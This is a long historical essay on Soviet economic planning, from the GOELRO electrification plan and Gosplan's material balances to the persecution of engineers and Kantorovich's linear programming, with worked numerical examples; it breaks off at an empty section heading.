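Soviet engineers were planning an economy without money in 1920, whereas the Technocrats never had to run one. Prices had risen about 100,000-fold since 1913, so figures in roubles were almost useless. That February, the government set up a commission called GOELRO, under the engineer Gleb Krzhizhanovskii, to plan the electrification of Russia. Coopersmith (1992), in *The Electrification of Russia, 1880–1926*, describes members working in barely heated rooms and trying to get army rations for their families. They delivered a plan of more than 500 pages in December, eight months late. In his speech *Communism is Soviet Power + Electrification of the Whole Country*, Lenin boasted that two hundred of the country's best scientific and technical men had worked on it.

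The commission wanted to build 30 large power stations in about ten years. Together they would supply 1,750 megawatts, roughly five times the country's pre-war capacity, and another 82 stations would follow. The planners expected industrial output to almost double, and they worked out what each industry would need in physical terms. To raise cement output from 27 million barrels a year to 50 million, for example, they allowed for 100,000 workers, 120 megawatts of generating capacity and a lot of machinery that Russia had previously imported.

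The thermal engineer Leonid Ramzin calculated a fuel balance for the whole country, including the villages. He found that wood, straw and manure had provided 60 to 80 per cent of all fuel since 1909, so electrification could make only a small difference to the total. Krzhizhanovskii called this a misunderstanding, and the commission continued to focus on industrial fuel. The commission may have been right to start with industry, where a power station had enough customers to justify its cost. But it was also choosing whose needs came first, which it could not decide from the fuel figures.

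By the end of 1926, the programme had built about a tenth of the planned capacity. The planners had counted on foreign loans and concessions for about a third of the total cost, but received far less. Soviet accounts usually date the plan's fulfilment to 1931. This is hard to verify, as Gvozdetsky and Budreyko explain in *A Manifest of Intentions*, written for the plan's centenary. The plan included stations begun before 1920, the government revised it throughout the 1920s, and planners used it in drafting the first five-year plan before anyone had assessed the results.

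Even so, the Soviet Union did build a network of large power stations much like the one the engineers had described, and GOELRO is probably the clearest case of a government carrying out an engineers' plan. The plan's focus on a few big projects helped, as did Lenin's personal effort to push it past other officials. It is less clear whether the plan was the best use of the money. In 1924, the country's electric utilities asked the government to fund small local stations first, because these would serve more people sooner. Coopersmith thinks that, from the towns' point of view, electricity would have spread faster and more widely if less of the money had gone to the big stations.

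### From the Politburo to the factory

In February 1921, the government created Gosplan, the state planning agency, which eventually had to plan the whole economy as GOELRO had tried to plan electrification. Its five-year plans were famous but had little effect on the daily operations of factories, which worked to annual and quarterly plans. In *Soviet Planning Archives*, Markevich and Gregory (2003) used formerly secret government and ministry files to reconstruct how officials made these shorter-term plans in the 1930s.

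The process began in June or July, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved a few broad figures. Quarterly plans began the same way. For the last quarter of 1936, the Politburo set total industrial output, investment, the number of railway wagons to load each day and the amounts of grain, sugar and vodka for sale. It normally left targets for particular products, except grain collections, to Gosplan.

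In the autumn, Gosplan's staff of about 700 specialists turned these into control figures, or provisional targets, for each ministry. The ministry divided its figures among its main administrations, each of which ran a branch such as metals or wool, and they divided theirs among factories. The factories then reported what materials they would need. These requests went back up the hierarchy until December, with bargaining at every level.

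Gosplan compared the requests with the expected supply by drawing up a material balance for each important good. In the form that Linz gives in the encyclopedia entry *Material Balances*, the planners had to make the two sides of this equation equal:

output + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports

Planners estimated industry's use of a good by multiplying each output target by a norm, the amount of that good needed to make one unit of the output. If the norm was 1.5 tons of coal per ton of steel, a target of 10 million tons of steel required 15 million tons of coal. They then added the needs of power stations and other coal users. According to the CIA's *A Survey of Economic Planning in the USSR* (1957), if there was too little coal, planners could raise the coal target, cut the output of less important users, import more or run down reserves.

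The government approved the plan around New Year. Ministries then shared out the materials, and factories signed supply contracts with one another.

### Why one correction is not enough

Raising one target upsets the others, as an imaginary economy with three products shows. Suppose that a ton of steel takes one ton of coal and 0.2 tons of machinery, a ton of coal takes 0.2 tons of machinery, and a ton of machinery takes one ton of steel. The planners start with targets that balance, in thousands of tons, of 10,000 for coal, 5,000 for steel and 4,000 for machinery. Steelworks use half the coal, and households burn the rest. Machine builders use 4,000 of the steel, and the railways use 1,000 for rails. Mines need 2,000 of the machinery, steelworks need 1,000, and the army takes 1,000.

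Now the Politburo orders 600 more for rails. The planners raise the steel target to 5,600, which leaves them short of coal and machinery. In each round of correction, they raise every target by the shortage they just found.

| Stage | Coal target | Steel target | Machinery target | Remaining shortages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | None |
| More steel for rails | 10,000 | 5,600 | 4,000 | Coal 600, machinery 120 |
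| After one round | 10,600 | 5,600 | 4,120 | Steel 120, machinery 120 |
| After two rounds | 10,600 | 5,720 | 4,240 | Coal 120, steel 120, machinery 24 |
| After three rounds | 10,720 | 5,840 | 4,264 | Coal 120, steel 24, machinery 48 |
| Full balance | 11,000 | 6,000 | 4,400 | None |

The first round fixes the coal shortage but creates a steel shortage, because making the extra machinery takes steel. After two rounds, all three goods are short. To give the railways 600 more, the country eventually has to make 1,000 more, because the extra machinery uses the other 400.

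If the planners stop after two rounds, someone has to go without 120,000 tons of coal, probably households, since Soviet planners gave consumers low priority. Alternatively, the planners could assume that steelworks will use 2.1 per cent less coal per ton of steel. The coal balance then closes on paper, although there is no more coal. Soviet planners regularly did something similar. The CIA reports that they took their norms for materials from the most efficient plants in an industry, to push the others to improve. An ordinary plant could then run short even if all its suppliers met their targets.

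With three goods, the planners could skip the rounds and solve three equations together. Gosplan had far too many goods to do this by hand, and each correction could mean more bargaining with ministries and factories. *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, a history of the planning debates, reports that the economist G. A. Fel'dman objected at the time, arguing that successive approximations were a useful supplement to a proper system of equations but turned planning into guesswork without one. Soviet mathematicians later tried to supply the equations.

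### Twenty-five million products

The CIA reported that the Soviet Union centrally allocated more than 1,600 goods around the time of Stalin's death in 1953. Popov (2022) estimates in *The central planning model of the Soviet Union of 1950-1970s* that Gosplan balanced about 2,000 broad product groups in the following decades. The state supply committee divided these into about 15,000 smaller groups, and the ministries into about 50,000. Each of the ministries' groups covered 10 to 15 specific products, so officials planned at most 750,000 items, while factories made about 25 million varieties.

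That is 3 per cent by number, though the planned goods included coal and steel, which mattered much more than most of the others. A balance for a broad group can also hide shortages within it. If the country has enough pipe in tons but half of it is the wrong width, the balance shows no shortage even though builders can't finish the job.

The CIA thought the system resembled the American economy in the Second World War, when the government also allocated vital materials directly. Soviet leaders put a few industries far ahead of everything else, which made the planners' task much easier. Planners could supply steelworks with coal first and leave other users with what remained. This approach is reasonable in a war but less useful when people want better clothes and furniture as well as more steel.

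### What the factories had reason to hide

Linz writes that Soviet planners set high targets and paid managers bonuses of up to 60 per cent of their monthly wage for meeting them. Managers therefore understated how much they could produce, as Taylor's slow workers had, and ordered more materials than they needed.

Managers also had a reason not to exceed their targets by much. Suppose a factory can make 110 tractors a week and has a target of 100. If it makes 110, the manager earns this year's bonus, but the planners may raise next year's target to 110, and then a single broken machine could cost everyone their bonus. It is safer to make 102. Economists call raising targets in this way ratcheting. The CIA describes planners doing the same with materials, allocating slightly less each period for the same output. Planners who do this are likely to get some real improvements, but they also teach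 managers to keep something in reserve.

The archives contain good evidence that factories inflated their requests for supplies. The minister for heavy industry was dismayed to learn that his factories had met their production plans for years while receiving only 40 to 50 per cent of what they had asked for. Some may have found materials unofficially, but many must have asked for far more than they needed. In December 1937, the ministry's head of supply complained that his department could not really check orders. He said it worked "on the basis of feel", giving one branch 100 units and another 90, then reversing the amounts in the next quarter to see what happened.

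A factory that received more supplies than it needed had good reason to hoard the surplus, because the next delivery might not come. Hoarding left less for other factories, and their shortages gave them a reason to hoard too.

Factories also gamed their targets, meeting them in ways that defeated their purpose. In *Soviet Planning*, Kushnirsky, drawing on almost 14 years at a research institute under Gosplan, explains that before a 1965 reform, the main measure of a factory's output included the value of unfinished goods. A factory could meet its plan by making too few products and piling up half-made ones. The government had tried to deal with this in 1937 by telling officials to judge factories by finished goods of the right type and quality. Markevich and Gregory suggest that such orders didn't work because many of the targets for things other than output did not exist, or factories filled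 them in afterwards.

### Plans without a final version

Plans often came late. Most metal plants received final approval for their 1937 plans in August or September of that year, and many large textile firms around Moscow had not seen an annual plan for years. In the meantime, factories worked from provisional agreements with their superiors. Markevich and Gregory do not think this proves the economy was unplanned. Governments and universities also start the year without an approved budget and still function.

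Worse, almost any superior could change the targets while work was under way. Midway through one quarter in 1937, the metals administration raised a steel plant's target for marketed output by 30 per cent. At a meeting of ministers in 1946, the aviation industry minister said it would be better to have one plan than to change it twenty times. Stalin considered any plan a first approximation that officials should keep revising as they learned more. He had a point, because no planner can foresee everything, but if one official raises the steel target and nobody adjusts the coal target to match, the plan no longer balances.

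Correcting a single target properly took a lot of work. In 1935, officials in the Gorky region asked to reduce their timber target from 25 million cubic metres to 23 million, partly because they didn't have enough horses. The chairman of Gosplan, the timber minister and the fuel commissioner sat on a commission to consider the request. They refused it but gave the region 50 more tractors. Gosplan and the ministries received thousands of petitions every quarter and could examine only a few this carefully.

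Central planners therefore had less control than the organisation chart implied. Each industrial ministry employed 1,000 to 8,000 specialists, compared with about 700 at Gosplan. Subordinates often drafted the orders their superiors signed, and the people who had to carry out the plan did most of the detailed planning.

### Growth and what might have happened instead

Soviet GDP per head rose by 80 per cent between 1928 and 1940, or about 5 per cent a year, according to slides by Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* Pig iron output rose 4.5-fold and electricity output ninefold.

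The best-known favourable account is *Farm to Factory* (2003), by the economic historian Robert Allen. He argued that heavy investment in industry and the movement of workers out of farming made the Soviet Union one of the world's most successful developing countries. Popov cites his finding that it grew faster than any country except Japan between 1928 and 1970. But Allen also found that forcing peasants onto collective farms was very harmful, and that the mixed economy of the 1920s would probably have done better without it.

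Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2017), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, compared Stalin's economy with a continuation of tsarist trends. Their model had two sectors, farming and everything else. They used data for 1885 to 1913 to estimate how far obstacles such as monopolies had kept workers and capital out of more productive uses. They then estimated what obstacles would have led a market economy to produce the Soviet figures.

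Sergei Guriev and his co-authors found that Stalin's policies were very effective at moving people into industry, but that productivity fell about 10 per cent short of the tsarist trend in farming and 7 per cent short in industry. In *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Guriev told Broadstreet that the Soviet economy ended up only slightly ahead of the tsarist trend. If tsarist Russia had also got rid of its industrial monopolies, GDP per head in 1940 would have been about 50 per cent higher than it was.

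So Allen and his critics agree that the movement of workers mattered most, but not on how much productivity suffered. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) gives a simple calculation of the gain from moving workers. In 1928, farming employed 87 per cent of workers but produced 48 per cent of GDP, so moving 20 per cent of the workforce from farming into industry would have raised GDP by 69 per cent if productivity in each sector had stayed the same. The result depends heavily on farming's share of the workforce. The 2012 slides put it at 74 per cent, which would reduce the gain to about 27 per cent.

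It is also hard to know how Russia's economy would have performed without the Bolsheviks in the 1930s, when much of the world was in a depression. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe a study by Korolev that predicted Russian growth from what happened in other countries after 1917. Its results for the 1930s vary with the method, but they generally put Russia below the level the Soviet Union reached. The Soviet Union grew fast, but there isn't strong evidence that it needed Stalin's methods to do so.

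The benefits also came late. In a 2013 working paper, Cheremukhin and colleagues estimated that under Stalin's policies people lost the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, then gained the equivalent of 16 per cent after 1941. These figures exclude the harm done by political repression.

Growth of GDP per head then slowed from 3.4 per cent a year in the 1950s to 0.7 per cent in the 1980s. Popov mainly blames ageing equipment. In the 1950s, planners could put most new investment into relieving shortages, but they also had to replace old machines once the factories of the 1930s began to wear out. Another explanation is that machines could not easily replace workers, so each extra machine added less. In the estimates Popov reproduces, overall efficiency growth fell from 2.8 per cent a year in the 1950s to below zero in the 1980s if this substitution was fairly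 easy, but stayed at about 1.1 per cent throughout if it was hard.

### Famine, pig iron and the planners' share of the blame

The famine of 1932–33 killed between five and eight million people, by most estimates. The government had forced peasants onto collective farms and went on taking grain from them while they starved. The Politburo set the grain collections itself, so material balances were not to blame. Early in 1933 it overrode the approved plan for distributing vehicles so that officials could collect more grain. The economist V. A. Bazarov had argued in the 1920s that a plan for farming could only be a forecast, because the harvest depended on the weather and on millions of separate peasant households.

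The target for pig iron in the first five-year plan was political too. Planners who worked from past trends thought the metal industry could produce four to six million tons at most. The party insisted on ten million, and in 1930 the planner N. A. Kovalevskii praised its "iron will". Output in 1932 was about six million tons. Any balance that relied on the other four million was wrong from the start, however careful Gosplan's arithmetic was. By then it was also dangerous to say so, because the state had begun to put engineers on trial.

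After Stalin died, Gosplan kept drawing up material balances for almost four decades without mass terror or another famine, so the method did not require either. But the shortages continued, and managers still had reason to hide what their factories could produce. Kushnirsky thought most of the planners he had worked with were well qualified and better ones would not have helped much. Planners still depended on reports from factories whose bonuses and future targets were based on those reports.

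## What happened to Soviet experts who gave unwelcome advice

The mining engineer Peter Palchinsky wanted engineers to help decide what the Soviet Union built, as well as how. He knew from experience that a government might punish such advice. In 1901, the tsar's officials sent him to Ukraine to find out why coal output was falling. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology*, he sent back tables showing that miners lived four families to a house, with earthen floors and poor sanitation. When he tried to publish his findings in a mining journal, the government exiled him to Siberia.

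Palchinsky later served the Provisional Government of 1917 and went to prison when the Bolsheviks overthrew it. A friend wrote to Lenin that Palchinsky's talents could be useful, and he was soon advising the new state. He was not a socialist, but *From Inzhener to ITR* (Vidumsky, 2011), a history of Soviet engineers, explains that he shared the Bolsheviks' enthusiasm for reorganising society rationally. He thought a mine or factory was a social and economic problem as well as a technical one, and that workers would produce more if they were healthy and decently housed.

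The historian Loren Graham made Palchinsky widely known with *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer* (1993). In a passage reprinted in Saint-Andre's *Revolt of the Engineers, Part III*, Graham writes that Palchinsky wanted the engineer to become "an active economic and industrial planner" who would suggest where development should occur and what form it should take. This went well beyond technical advice, since the site of a dam, for example, determines whose land it will flood. Palchinsky's experience gave him a strong claim to be heard on such questions, but not to decide them alone.

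He also helped to found an engineers' association that the Communist Party did not control. But almost all Russian engineers worked for the state, which made them unusually dependent on it. They had no other employer to turn to, and the state also ran the secret police. A patron can do a lot of damage just by withdrawing trust, as the American government did when it cancelled the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954.

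In 1927, Palchinsky criticised the plan for a giant steelworks at Magnitogorsk in the Urals. *Three USSR Engineering Disasters*, a set of lecture notes on Graham's book, lists his objections. The site had no water transport, no coal and no workforce nearby, and nobody had studied how much iron ore it contained. He also warned against building huge hydroelectric dams without detailed river surveys or estimates of what it would cost to transmit the power. He asked the government to find out more before committing itself, but did not oppose industrialisation.

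The secret police, then called the OGPU, arrested him in April 1928 and shot him without a trial in May 1929. According to Science Musings' *Martyred by technology run amok* (1993), Graham thinks they probably did so because he refused to confess, even under torture. The Hokitika Guardian (1929), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the police had executed him and two railway specialists for plotting to disorganise the gold and platinum industries and the railways.

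One of the other two was Nikolai von Meck, who had recommended longer and heavier freight trains. In a passage from *The Gulag Archipelago* that Executed Today reprints, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn says the police treated this advice as a plot to wear out the track. He adds that a later railway commissar received a medal for ordering much heavier loads, and that engineers who objected that the trains would break down were shot too. Solzhenitsyn was writing as a bitter satirist, but if his account is right, von Meck was executed for recommending what soon became policy.

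### Two trials

The first big trial of engineers opened in May 1928, while Palchinsky was in prison. The state accused 53 men from the Donbas coal industry of sabotaging mines on behalf of the former owners and foreign governments. People called it the Shakhty trial, after the mining town where the investigation had begun. Sixteen of the accused pleaded guilty, 13 partly guilty and 24 not guilty, according to the Auckland Star's *Donetz Trial* (1928). One man tried to withdraw his confession in court, saying he had signed it because of threats. The judges acquitted four men, sent 38 to prison and sentenced 11 to death. The state executed five of those 11.

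*The Staging Dictatorship* (Krasilnikov, 2018) draws on the investigators' files and unpublished transcripts and argues that the Party staged the trial mainly for workers, whose strikes had become more frequent. In 1925, the best-qualified specialists in metallurgy earned five or six times as much as a skilled worker. The police began with workers' ordinary complaints about low rates and late wages, then looked for political motives behind them. In April 1927, for example, workers complained that a mine manager named Gavrishenko had not paid their bonuses. The police arrested him in June and questioned 72 witnesses. The following January, he jumped to his death from a window during an interrogation.

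Blaming the engineers turned the workers' anger away from the state, which was their real employer. Vidumsky points out that the trials also helped Stalin discredit Party moderates such as Aleksei Rykov, the head of the government, who opposed the arrests. Lower-ranking officials used the secret police, the OGPU, in their own disputes. Fitzpatrick (1983) describes the use of the "OGPU card" in a rivalry between the council that ran industry and the inspectorate that checked its work.

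The Industrial Party trial followed in November 1930. Prosecutors claimed that eight senior engineers had led a secret party with 2,000 other members, which sabotaged industry and planned to seize power with the help of foreign armies. They also accused the engineers of wanting to turn the Soviet Union into a technocracy. The chief defendant was Leonid Ramzin, who had calculated the fuel balance for Lenin's electrification plan. Ramzin had argued that small coal-burning stations would industrialise the Dnieper region more cheaply than the giant Dneprostroi dam. At the trial, such criticism counted as evidence of hostility to the state.

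Before the police arrested Ramzin, Stalin wrote in a letter that August that Ramzin "must definitely be arrested", along with V. A. Bazarov, the economist who had said that a plan for farming could only be a forecast. After reading Ramzin's confession in October, Stalin told the police which subjects to press the others on.

The prosecution relied entirely on confessions and on testimony from engineers already in prison. *Wreckers on Trial* (Rothstein, 1931), a pro-Soviet record of the proceedings, shows the defendants' statements continuing through the first three days. Ramzin spoke for three hours and denounced his colleagues. *Doodstraffen voor 'Industriëlen'*, a Dutch account, reports that the court sentenced five of the eight defendants to death. The government commuted the sentences. Ramzin continued his research in prison, won a Stalin Prize in 1943 and got his job as a professor back.

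Estimates of how many engineers the police arrested between 1928 and 1932 range from 2,000, the official Soviet figure, to 7,000, from an exiled socialist newspaper with sources inside Russia. The official figure is probably too low, because in 1931 the authorities charged 2,520 specialists in the Moscow region alone, although some of them may not have been engineers. Most of the engineers arrested were university-trained and worked in heavy industry, a group of little more than 10,000.

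### Working to orders

The state depended on the people it was arresting. In June 1928, the OGPU suspected 20 of the 40 engineers in Smolensk but asked to remove them gradually, "so as not to denude industry". Elsewhere there was pressure to find more suspects, and the central authorities rebuked a soap factory in Kazan for failing to make any arrests.

In April 1929, Stalin attacked the moderates for blaming economic trouble on accidental causes such as incompetence. By that reasoning, somebody must have caused each failure on purpose. An engineer who predicted that a project would fail was in danger if it did, because the warning could serve as evidence that he had wanted it to. Keeping quiet was not safe either, since the authorities came to treat any fatal accident as sabotage, and an engineer's best protection was an order from a superior.

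Engineers quickly learned not to take initiative. According to a 1931 report from the Donbas, even a responsible specialist with a valuable suggestion would wait for somebody else to act on it, and the only initiative allowed in the mines was action "on orders from above". The following year, the American engineer Zara Witkin spent three days going from office to office looking for someone willing to approve a simple timber depot.

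Stalin told H. G. Wells in 1934 that an engineer works "as he is ordered", in the interests of his employers, rather than as he would like to. He seems to have been talking about capitalism, and Veblen had said much the same of American engineers, but it was at least as true of engineers in the Soviet Union.

By then the worst of the campaign was over. The economy was in chaos by 1931, and Stalin announced that many of the old specialists had come over to the Soviet side. The Moscow region had 1,620 criminal cases for sabotage in the first nine months of that year and 56 in the last three. Engineers got better food and housing, and at Magnitogorsk in 1935 an average technician earned 1,527 roubles a month, compared with 407 for a labourer. They were much safer and richer than before, but this depended entirely on Stalin, who could change his mind again.

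Open criticism of the plan largely stopped. Officials could still haggle over targets and supplies, as the Gorky region did over its timber in 1935, but arguing against a project Stalin favoured was much more dangerous.

### The canal that became shallower

The White Sea–Baltic Canal is the best-documented case of a warning that the leadership received and overrode. In *The White Sea–Baltic Canal*, Morukov traced the project through the archives of the Gulag, the prison-camp system. In the spring of 1930, a government report proposed a canal 18 feet deep, so that warships and cargo could pass between the two seas. Even Stalin's ally Vyacheslav Molotov doubted that it was worth building and found the economic case unclear.

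That summer, the designers reported that they could not reach 18 feet in the two years allowed. They needed 30 dredgers, which Soviet industry did not make, and the estimated cost had risen to 353 million roubles. When Stalin heard that Rykov and another official wanted to halt the northern section, he wrote to Molotov that it was necessary "to attack and punish them".

The government then reduced the depth to between 10 and 12 feet, capped the cost at 70 million roubles, refused to buy foreign equipment and used prisoners for the work. Since the Gulag had only two dredging engineers among its prisoners, two of its officials suggested that "a few skilled workers be arrested". The chief engineer, N. I. Khrustalev, was a prisoner convicted of sabotage. He and his colleagues improvised, building lock gates out of wood and smelting their own iron in primitive furnaces, but they were in no position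 to ask whether the canal was worth digging.

The canal was due by the end of 1932 but opened in May 1933. It cost 101 million roubles, against a final estimate of 88 million. Morukov nevertheless calls it on time and on budget. In 1931 alone, 1,438 prisoners died, and the death rate rose later as food ran short.

In 1940, the canal carried a million tons of cargo, 44 per cent of its capacity. The military justification for it was stronger. The navy moved ships, including destroyers and submarines, through it 17 times before the war, and Finnish and German officers took it seriously. The critics who call the canal useless are therefore wrong.

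The designers rightly worked out within about three months that the country could not build the canal it wanted in the time and with the equipment available. Their findings did not correct the mistake, because anyone who used their figures to argue for stopping risked punishment. Worse, the leadership concluded that prison labour was a cheap way around such objections. It transferred more large projects from civilian ministries to the Gulag, which by the mid-1930s was the country's biggest construction organisation.

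In genetics, the Party went further and chose who counted as an expert. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the existence of genes and promised to improve crops quickly by changing their growing conditions. Bailes (1980) explains that Lysenko drew support from "practicals", people who had learned their work on the job, and from philosophers who called his views true "proletarian science". The leading Soviet geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison in 1943. In 1948, Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had approved his position, and geneticists across the country lost their posts. Ministers who wanted scientific advice on heredity then got it from professors and academicians who supported Lysenko.

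### Narrow engineers and good rockets

Graham argues that the attack on engineers like Palchinsky did lasting harm. As American Heritage's *Why The Soviet Union Died* summarises his book, engineers no longer felt free to criticise the state's projects or even to study them properly, and this fear gradually helped to paralyse the economy. Graham also thinks engineers specialised very narrowly to avoid politics. He once met a woman whose engineering degree was in "ball-bearings for paper mills".

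Her case was not unusual. By 1936, Soviet engineers could train in about 900 specialities, with separate degrees for designing locomotives and railway wagons. They learned little about comparing costs. In 1932, Witkin attended a technical council where none of the engineers could work out what a building would cost or how much material it would need.

But Vidumsky attributes the narrow training mostly to haste and to the fact that each industry ran schools for its own needs, so fear was probably not the main reason. The number of engineers in industry rose from 18,000 to 74,000 during the first five-year plan, and giving so many people a broad education so quickly would have been very hard.

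Graham's thesis also has to explain the atomic bomb, the first satellite and the first man in space. Vidumsky points out that the military and space programmes got the best graduates, generous funding, bonuses for new ideas and the leaders' personal attention. But engineers in these fields were not spared the terror. Lienhard describes how Stalin jailed the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and nearly 500 aeronautical engineers after planes built to break distance and altitude records could not match German fighters. Sergei Korolev, who later led the space programme, had also been in the camps.

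Weapons engineers had a great advantage in that their mistakes were hard to hide. It was obvious when a rocket failed to reach orbit, and leaders cared about such failures because they feared the United States. They could much more easily ignore a canal that carried too few ships. This suggests that punishing critics damaged technical skill less than it damaged decisions about what to build.

Overriding expert advice was not always as foolish as it looked. Workers at Magnitogorsk were promised a garden city but got barracks with open sewers, in the path of the furnace fumes. During the Second World War, however, the plant made steel far beyond the reach of the German army, a benefit that Palchinsky's objections about coal and transport did not address.

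The trials cannot explain the whole Soviet decline, since growth was still fast in the 1950s. But some of the fear lasted. Two years after Stalin's death, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 1955) described "a constant flight from responsibility" as engineers left production for administration or teaching.

*Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* (2020) argues that scientists and engineers also helped to shape the Soviet state, from its foundations in the 1920s to the reforms of the 1980s. Many of the workers whom Stalin had sent to engineering schools rose through the Party. By the 1970s, more than three quarters of recent Politburo members, including Leonid Brezhnev, came from the technical professions, according to Bailes's *Technology and Society under Lenin and Stalin* (1978). They owed their power to the Party rather than to their expertise, so this was not technocracy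 in the strict sense.

Bailes notes that the same professions produced the largest group of dissidents, among them Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Disagreeing with the leadership was dangerous even though so many of its members were engineers. In 1980, after Sakharov criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, Brezhnev's government banished him to the city of Gorky.

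## How mathematicians tried to compute the best plan

Planners could use material balances to find a shortage of steel, but not to decide which use of the steel was worth most. In 1920, a year before the Soviet government created Gosplan, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners would have no rational way to make such choices. His essay began the socialist calculation debate, which was about whether a state that owned all the factories could work out how best to use them.

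### Steel, labour and missing prices

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig summarise Mises's objection in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). If nobody can privately own steel or machine tools, nobody trades them, and they have no market prices. Suppose engineers can build a railway through a mountain with 50,000 tons of steel and 10 million hours of labour, or around it with 80,000 tons and 6 million hours. The longer route is cheaper only if a ton of steel is worth less than about 133 hours of labour, and engineers cannot determine that by measurement.

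In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could set the prices themselves. A planning board would announce a price for steel, and managers would choose the cheapest way to produce at the announced prices. The board would raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. It would need to track shortages and surpluses, but not how each factory worked.

Lange later thought that computers had made even this unnecessary. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, two years after his death, he wrote that he would now answer his critics by solving the equations on a computer in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. He did not want to abolish it, since computers had limits too, but he thought mathematical planning was much better for long-term investment, because current prices are a poor guide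 to conditions decades ahead.

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, had already argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the main difficulty was knowing what to put in the equations, rather than solving them, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people. One person knows of a ship that will sail half empty, and another knows of surplus stock that could cover a shortage. Some of this knowledge is out of date before anyone can report it, and people can't put some of it into words. Hayek thought prices made much of the reporting unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and buyers all over the world use less of it without having to know why.

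### Two machines and two kinds of wood

While Lange and Hayek were arguing, Leonid Kantorovich, a young mathematician in Leningrad, found a way to derive prices from a plan. In 1937, engineers from the Plywood Trust brought him a problem, according to Gardner's *L. V. Kantorovich* (1990). They had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood, and each machine worked at a different speed on each kind. They wanted to peel as much wood as possible while keeping the kinds in fixed proportions.

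Gardner explains the solution with two machines and two woods. In a version of his example with hours added, machine A peels 10 sheets of birch or pine an hour, and machine B peels 20 of birch or 40 of pine. Each machine runs for six hours a day. The factory needs equal numbers of birch and pine sheets, so only matched pairs count.

| Schedule | Birch sheets | Pine sheets | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
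| Both machines divide their day equally | 90 | 150 | 90 |
| A peels only pine; B peels birch for 5 hours and pine for 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A peels only birch; B peels birch for 3 hours and pine for 3 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The last schedule is the best. Machine B is faster with both woods, but its advantage is greater with pine, so machine A should do as much of the birch as it can.

In mathematical terms, if machine A spends *a* hours on birch and machine B spends *b* hours, the task is to make the number of pairs, *p*, as large as possible while

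*p* ≤ 10*a* + 20*b*

*p* ≤ 10(6 − *a*) + 40(6 − *b*)

with *a* and *b* both between 0 and 6. These conditions contain no squares or products of the unknowns, so their limits are straight lines or flat surfaces on a graph. Mathematicians call this kind of problem linear programming.

The shadow price of a machine hour is the number of extra pairs the factory could make with one more hour on that machine. An extra hour on machine A produces 10 more birch sheets. To keep the two woods equal, machine B can then switch from birch to pine for ten minutes, which loses 3⅓ birch sheets and adds 6⅔ pine sheets, so the factory gains 6⅔ pairs. With an extra hour on machine B, the factory should peel birch for 40 minutes and pine for 20, which gains 13⅓ pairs, twice as many as an extra hour on machine A.

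The shadow prices also prove that 120 pairs is the maximum. At these prices, a birch sheet is worth two thirds of a pair and a pine sheet one third. Whatever the machines peel, machine A can produce at most 6⅔ pairs' worth of wood an hour and machine B at most 13⅓. Over six hours, they can therefore produce at most 40 plus 80, or 120 pairs.

A manager who knew only these prices would put machine A on birch, because birch is worth twice as much per sheet. But on machine B, an hour of birch and an hour of pine are worth the same, so the manager could not tell from the prices how to divide the machine's time between them, and somebody would still have to set the quantities.

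Kantorovich found the prices by guessing and correcting. At starting prices of 5 for birch and 3 for pine, machine B earns more from pine and peels nothing else, leaving too little birch. Raising the birch price to 6 makes the two woods equally worthwhile on machine B, which solves the problem. This is much like Lange's trial and error, except that the shortages occur only on paper. The eight-machine problem takes seven rounds. Kantorovich had no rule certain to work on every larger problem, but the American mathematician George Dantzig later found one, called the simplex algorithm.

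### Why the prices were unwelcome

Kantorovich had partly answered Mises. He could calculate what an hour on each machine was worth even though nobody had bought or sold the machines. In principle, planners could do the same for the steel and labour in a railway. But they would have to know what every machine in the country could do, and in what proportions they wanted the products. The plywood engineers could measure what their own machines did and had already settled the proportions. Gardner notes that Kantorovich took little interest in which institutions could supply this information for a whole economy.

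The result was also a problem for anyone who hoped to plan without prices. Even if planners set only quantities, the best plan implies a set of prices, and managers who maximise value at different prices will depart from it. Prices based on energy alone would have led managers away from the best plan in this way.

Soviet doctrine held that labour was the only source of value. Kantorovich's method put a price on anything scarce, including land, water and forests, which planners had treated as free. In plans covering several years, it also produced something that worked like an interest rate. Kantorovich renamed his prices "objectively determined valuations" and tried to show that, in the best plan, they were proportional to the labour each product required. Shalizi points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that the same proof would work for any other input, so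 it would equally support a theory that water is the source of value. He suspects that Kantorovich knew this and included the argument as political cover.

The method also implied that the existing plan was wasteful, which was dangerous to say under Stalin. Kantorovich wrote to Gosplan proposing price reform, and Gosplan replied that none was needed. He recalled that at a meeting in 1943, a statistician objected that the person who talked about an optimum was "the fascist Pareto", an Italian economist. Kantorovich gave up economics that year and was depressed for a long time afterwards.

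Kantorovich still got into trouble when other people used his work. A railway-car factory in Leningrad used his method to cut sheet metal and halved its scrap. Local steel plants had been relying on that scrap, and nobody had adjusted their supplies to make up for the loss. The Party summoned Kantorovich to answer a charge of sabotaging the economy, but the military rescued him because it needed him for the atomic programme.

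Kantorovich was able to publish his main book on planning in 1959, after Stalin's death, and he shared the Nobel prize for economics in 1975. Planners accepted his methods for cutting materials and routing freight but never let him set the country's prices. His supporters had hoped for much more, and in 1954 one of them wrote to the Soviet premier that optimisation could raise national output by at least 50 per cent.

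### A thousand years for one plan

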